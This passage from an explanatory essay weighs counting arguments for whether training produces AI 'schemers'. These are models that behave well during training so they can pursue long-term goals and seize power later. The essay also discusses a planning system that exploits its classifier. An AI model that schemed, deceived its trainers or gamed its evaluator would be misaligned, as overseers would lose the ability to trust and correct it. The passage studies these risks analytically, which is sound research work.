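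Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead start from a trained network and estimate the volume of nearby networks that behave in nearly the same way. For Pythia, a small language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated the chance of drawing such a network from the distribution of initial weights. Its outputs had to stay within 0.01 nats of the trained model's, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. This estimates the volume around one solution that training found. Testing the volume hypothesis would also require the volume of the solutions that training did not find, including those far away in parameter space.

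The small experiments are also of little help in predicting what happens in large models. More data generally reduced the advantage of training over sampling in Pakman and colleagues' networks, while more width increased it in Peleg and Hein's. Developers of large models increase both at once, and no experiment has measured which effect is stronger at that scale.

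## Which count to trust, and what it says about an AI's goals

Counts of functions, tapes and parameter settings can disagree. People who weight the items in any of these counts equally usually rely on the *principle of indifference*, which makes alternatives equally probable when there is no reason to prefer one over another. The philosopher Michael Huemer sets out the case for it in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). If a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe something, then someone with no reason to prefer either of two alternatives has equal reason to believe each, so the two must be equally probable. This argument is hard to dispute if reasons come in measurable amounts, but applying the principle requires deciding what the alternatives are, which is difficult.

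### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example of this trouble in 1889. He took an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

| What gets equal weight | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
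| Each position of the endpoints | If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other must be on the arc between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Each distance from the centre | The chord must pass within half a radius of the centre | 1/2 |
| Each position of the midpoint | The midpoint must be in a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

All three calculations are correct. They give different answers for the same reason that equal weight on slopes gives a different answer from equal weight on angles. For instance, spreading chord midpoints evenly over the disc puts fewer chords near the centre, where the long ones are, than spreading their distances from the centre evenly.

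Each answer is right for some physical procedure. Spinning a pointer twice to choose the endpoints gives 1/3, throwing straws at the circle from far away gives 1/2, and throwing a dart to choose the midpoint gives 1/4. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer should not depend on the circle's size or position, since the problem specifies neither, and that only 1/2 meets this condition. Alon Drory replied in 2015 that the same condition can yield any of the three answers, depending on the procedure one imagines.

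### Responses to the paradox

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether. They argue that coins and dice don't support it as a general rule, because people make them to be fair. If every orientation of a die were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner. The principle would also give every event a probability of 50 per cent if we divided the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

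Carlsmith objected in the comments that they offered no alternative to the principle of indifference. If one of a town's thousand inhabitants is a murderer, most people would start by giving each inhabitant about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to make this true. Anyone who rejects the principle has to explain why that seems sensible.

Huemer keeps the principle but restricts it. The restriction matters for learning, as his paper shows with a process that produces either A or B on each trial. If every sequence of results has equal weight, the next result is A with probability 1/2, however many As came before. This is the function count again. If every *proportion* of As has equal weight instead, a run of n As has probability 1/(n + 1), and the probability of another A after that run is

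(n + 1)/(n + 2).

If all proportions of As get equal weight, then after eight As the probability that the next case is an A is 9/10. In the sixteen-input example, let A mean that the output equals the input. The eight training points are all As, so at input 8 the output 8 has probability 9/10. But if A means that the output is the remainder after dividing the input by 8, the same points are again all As, and the output 0 has probability 9/10 instead. Equal weight on proportions therefore supports learning from experience only after someone has chosen a pattern. Huemer sets aside artificial patterns from the start, but taking a remainder is hardly artificial.

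Huemer proposes choosing between sequences and proportions by giving equal weight to the possibilities for whatever comes first in the order of explanation, as causes come before their effects and parts before wholes. One of his examples is a 100-mile car trip that took between one and two hours. The probability that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally likely, and 2/3 if all average speeds are. Since speed explains duration, Huemer's proposal would favour 2/3.

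A network's parameters explain which function it computes, so the same restriction rules out giving functions equal weight. Turner also objected to counting functions, but he thought the published essay was weaker than the draft because it blamed indifference reasoning in general. Belrose replied that indifference reasoning in general *is* inappropriate. If Turner is right, someone could repair a counting argument by counting parameter settings instead, whereas if Belrose is right, they would still have to justify how much weight they give each setting.

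A measure over initial parameters is easy to justify without appealing to indifference, because engineers choose a distribution and a computer draws from it. Belrose said that the correct version of the count uses this distribution as its measure and is therefore not a counting argument, but allowed that the disagreement might be about terminology. The experiments that sampled random networks measured how often an actual procedure produces each function, so by this usage they were not counting either. We need that frequency to make a prediction, though training then changes the parameters.

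Hubinger's requirement is looser. He would accept any formalism that is mathematically consistent and predicts generalisation. He was willing in principle to count over real parameter space, but thought nobody understands that space well enough to do it. Belrose suggested the Gaussian process that wide networks approach as a realistic prior. Hubinger replied that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it is hard to connect such low-level properties with something like deception. Belrose then challenged him to make the argument with that prior, but neither supplied the calculation.

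### The counting argument for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals, understands its situation, and has gone through ordinary training on varied real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The two estimates are for slightly different events, but the gap is large under any reading.

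Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode (one stretch of training). Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would get high reward. The first has the goal of getting gold coins in the episode, the second has the goal of getting something that nearly always comes with them, and the third has the goal of getting the reward itself. The fourth, the schemer, has a goal that extends beyond the episode, such as paperclips or human happiness over all time, and collects coins because doing well in training helps it get power later.

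The first three need fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. According to what Carlsmith calls the *strict* counting argument, SGD should therefore select a schemer, other things equal, because there are "more" schemers that get high reward. He does not endorse this argument, because it assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any individual model that gets high reward. He also notes that the space of possible goals seems to be infinite, so it would need a measure, although a real computer can store only finitely many parameter settings.

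Carlsmith compares the strict argument with the claim that nobody will ever build a working car because most arrangements of car parts don't work. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each training step can halve the set of candidates, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith made up the ratio, and the steps rule out schemers only if schemers get less reward than the alternatives or SGD disfavours them in some other way.

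Carlsmith finds what he calls the *hazy* counting argument more persuasive, though he considers it unprincipled and informal. He argues that there seem to be "lots of ways" to be a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong account of why training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters here, since he would not give the same weight to the hypothesis that a model plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises.

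In an earlier talk, Hubinger made a version of the argument by comparing models to three people. A model that shares its developers' goals exactly is like Christ, who wants what God wants. One that looks up what they want is like Martin Luther with his Bible, and a schemer is like Blaise Pascal, who behaves well because of what may happen later. Hubinger said there is essentially one Christ, but there are several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals. A participant with some sympathy for the argument objected that neural networks don't have "only one Christ", because many settings of the weights are equivalent. Hubinger had rejected step 2 of his own exercise, that the line has just one implementation, for the same reason. Correcting the mistake doesn't by itself reduce the Pascals' numerical lead, since they have equivalent settings too.

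### The parody and the restaurants

Belrose and Pope think their parody about overfitting also refutes the hazy argument, since one could equally have said there are lots of ways to overfit. Carlsmith agrees that hazy reasoning would have given overfitting a "hefty" probability, but does not think this would have been unreasonable before anyone knew how networks behave.

In Carlsmith's analogy, a man named Bob eats out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows only this should think he quite likely chose a Chinese restaurant. They then learn that Bob played golf the week before, when he could choose from a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Carlsmith doubts that this should much change their opinion about the restaurant. It would be different if Bob had gone out of his way for Mexican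 food in another city, because that would reveal a relevant preference.

The analogy is fair about the logic but understates the evidence, because networks have generalised on many tasks, not just one. If Bob had passed over the most common option hundreds of times, the number of Chinese restaurants would be weak evidence of where he ate. We would still need to know what those occasions have in common, and Carlsmith asks for a property that generalising solutions have and schemers lack. "Behaves the same in training and afterwards" needs more argument to qualify, because a schemer also pursues one goal throughout. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but some people think schemers are simple too.

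The parody is decisive against arguments that count functions. Belrose thinks the argument about goals is most naturally read that way, and that the versions that count parameters or programs are weaker. Belrose regards the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers as a substantive empirical one that could easily be false. It could also be true, and the parody doesn't show which.

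### "The goal is", followed by anything

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the argument in a later discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He holds that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. In terms of counting, the list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "is", the computer reads whatever bits happen to come next and treats them as the goal.

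This is correct for programs on an endless tape. Suppose "the goal is" takes 30 bits and naming a goal takes 50 more. The phrase alone has weight 2^-30, and the phrase followed by one particular goal has weight 2^-80. There are 2^50 ways to fill the 50 bits, so their weights add up to 2^-30, the same as the phrase alone.

The figure of 50 bits comes from a separate discussion of simplicity, in which Carlsmith supposed that a model has 2^50 concepts it could turn into goals. A 50-bit pointer can pick out any of them, so at one parameter per bit, a model that can take the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. He concluded that the saving is probably tiny. In a count, however, 50 bits are a factor of about 10^15. Both calculations are right. The saving measures how much capacity training could put to better use, while the factor of 10^15 measures how many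 more settings one kind of model has. That factor would affect only a learner that picks solutions roughly in proportion to their volume.

Schemers may also need some number s of extra fixed bits for reasoning about when to play along and when to defect. If exactly one filling of the slot gives the intended goal and all the others lead to scheming, the ratio of schemers to non-schemers is then about 2^(50 − s).

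| Extra fixed bits for scheming | Schemers for each non-schemer |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 10^15 |
| 20 | about a billion |
| 50 | 1 |
| 60 | about 1/1,000 |

Byrnes would put s near zero. He argues that anyone asking about a powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so every candidate must include the bits for these abilities. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, which would count against it under a speed prior, but thinks this evidence might be infinitesimal. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the extra reasoning needs extra parameters. Even if every candidate can plan and deceive, a model may still need some further connection before these abilities determine what it does in training.

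The same arithmetic shows why a count can favour the line over lookup tables and also favour schemers over non-schemers. Each training point adds 4 fixed bits to a lookup table but none to a schemer's goal, as long as every goal leads to the same behaviour in training. The line's program is also complete after 20 bits, whereas in Byrnes's picture every model has something after "is".

A reviewer of the essay asked what counting contributes once the hypotheses have unequal weights. Counting works for lottery tickets because each has the same chance. But suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that you multiply the number of cases by their relative probability, and that under every measure he considered reasonable, most of the weight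 falls on goals people would not want.

The reviewer is right that the number of goals doesn't determine the schemers' lead on its own. If training made the intended goal so prominent that its pointer took 10 bits instead of 50, its weight within the slot would be 2^-10. With s at zero, the schemers' lead would then fall from 10^15 to about 1,000, even though the number of goals hadn't changed. Byrnes's equivalence still holds, because it concerns total weight, but it doesn't determine the weights.

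### What the argument has to assume

The argument works only if a model has a separate slot for its goal, so that the same machinery can serve any goal. Carlsmith says that some analyses assume this picture of a "goal-achieving engine" cleanly separable from its "goal slot", but he has doubts about it. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot. They cite Beren Millidge, who points out that full flexibility is inefficient, since a model has to retain information that is useless for its present goal and might matter only for another. Networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than ones assembled from reusable modules.

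They add that an explicit objective inside a system may not be its goal in any useful sense. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate N operation plans, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice suit. If N is very large, they expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room forever without operating. They do not expect it to plot against the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

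Belrose and Pope prefer to treat goals as summaries of behaviour. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals explain some behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there. Belrose later described this part of the essay as an argument in the alternative, aimed at readers who accept Huemer's restriction and think that goals are basic enough for indifference to apply to them. But even a real goal slot would not be basic in Huemer's sense, because the weights and the training process would explain its contents. Assigning equal probability to goals would therefore still need a defence.

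If networks have no slot, the comparison is between different designs. A model that learned the task directly might have more or fewer fixed bits than a schemer, and we can't tell which from the length of the list of goals.

The contents of the slot must also make no difference, or almost none, to behaviour in training. If each wrong goal had, independently on each task, a 1 per cent chance of producing behaviour that training would eliminate, about 3,450 tasks would remove a lead of 2^50. Byrnes expects no difference because he thinks a sufficiently capable model can serve any goal best by giving the right answers until training is over. He does not claim this of weaker systems, and he agreed that counting arguments would be negligible evidence if scheming were not a serious possibility for other reasons.

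The reviewer's example of such a weaker system came from a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, although a vast number of other rules also fitted the new episodes. Training could act on the unwanted goal because it showed in the agent's behaviour once the coin moved, whereas a schemer would have gone to the coin wherever it was.

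Finally, the measure has to resemble the one that training induces. Byrnes's arbitrary bits are whatever the computer's memory happened to contain, but SGD may change any parameter that affects the loss, and a goal that guides behaviour in training presumably affects the loss somewhere. Carlsmith notes that if training selected strongly for simple goals regardless of its path, a model rewarded for gold coins should end up with a goal like maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of that prediction. A slot filled at random would lead to goals at least as remote from training. If goals instead stay close to what training made prominent, both the intended goal and wanting reward gain weight.

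If any one of these assumptions fails, Belrose and Pope have blocked the argument. Their estimate of 0.1 per cent needs further support, because removing a reason to expect scheming does not give a reason to expect its absence. They briefly offer some reasons of that second kind. One is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs do, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly on subtle signs that it could succeed. Random ReLU networks do have this bias, but it does not exclude useful sharp changes, since trained language models learn to respond very differently to a question when "not" is added to it. Carlsmith thought that direct evidence of this kind, if it held up, would matter more than the merits of the principle of indifference.

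### Bertrand's problem and AI goals

In May 2026, a forum post applied Bertrand's problem to the argument that an AI's goals will probably be fatal to humanity because few possible goals are compatible with human survival. Its author argued that counting goals means projecting complicated future minds onto a space that people find easier to think about. Projections distort proportions, just as some maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The remedy is to study the process that selects the minds.

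One commenter objected that the same problem arises in choosing which space to spread one's uncertainty over. There are many such spaces, and minds that value human happiness have a large share in almost none of them. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", open to the same objection. That reply is fair, because saying "almost none" of the possible spaces again requires a measure over those spaces.

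The commenter then proposed a specific space, all the settings of an enormous transformer's weights at a stated numerical precision. A tiny fraction would be superintelligent, and a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. The author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point and answered with an analogy from biology. Hardly any of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly.

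The commenter is probably right about random weights, but the same is true of skills that networks learn easily. A random network almost never recognises handwritten digits. Sampled networks recognised them fairly well only once the sampling kept those that fitted several hundred labelled images. The relevant share is therefore the share of friendly systems among those that training would produce, and the share among all weight settings does not determine it. The commenter's own illustrative odds allow for this, starting at less than one in a number with thousands of digits and rising to roughly 20 per cent after training on text and 50 per cent after further training. He described these as the first numbers that came to mind, and said that estimating how training changes the odds is almost all of the work.

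Another reader complained that the post was an argument against probabilistic reasoning about anything new. The author denied this and claimed only that Bayesian reasoning does not determine where priors come from, and that counting goals is a poor way to choose them. When asked about an imaginary bet of a billion dollars if AI spares humanity against one cent if it does not, the author admitted having some implied probabilities but would not want to bet at close to even odds. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author also conceded that counting arguments are some evidence, but thought they should carry less weight the further the counted space is from how developers actually train these systems.
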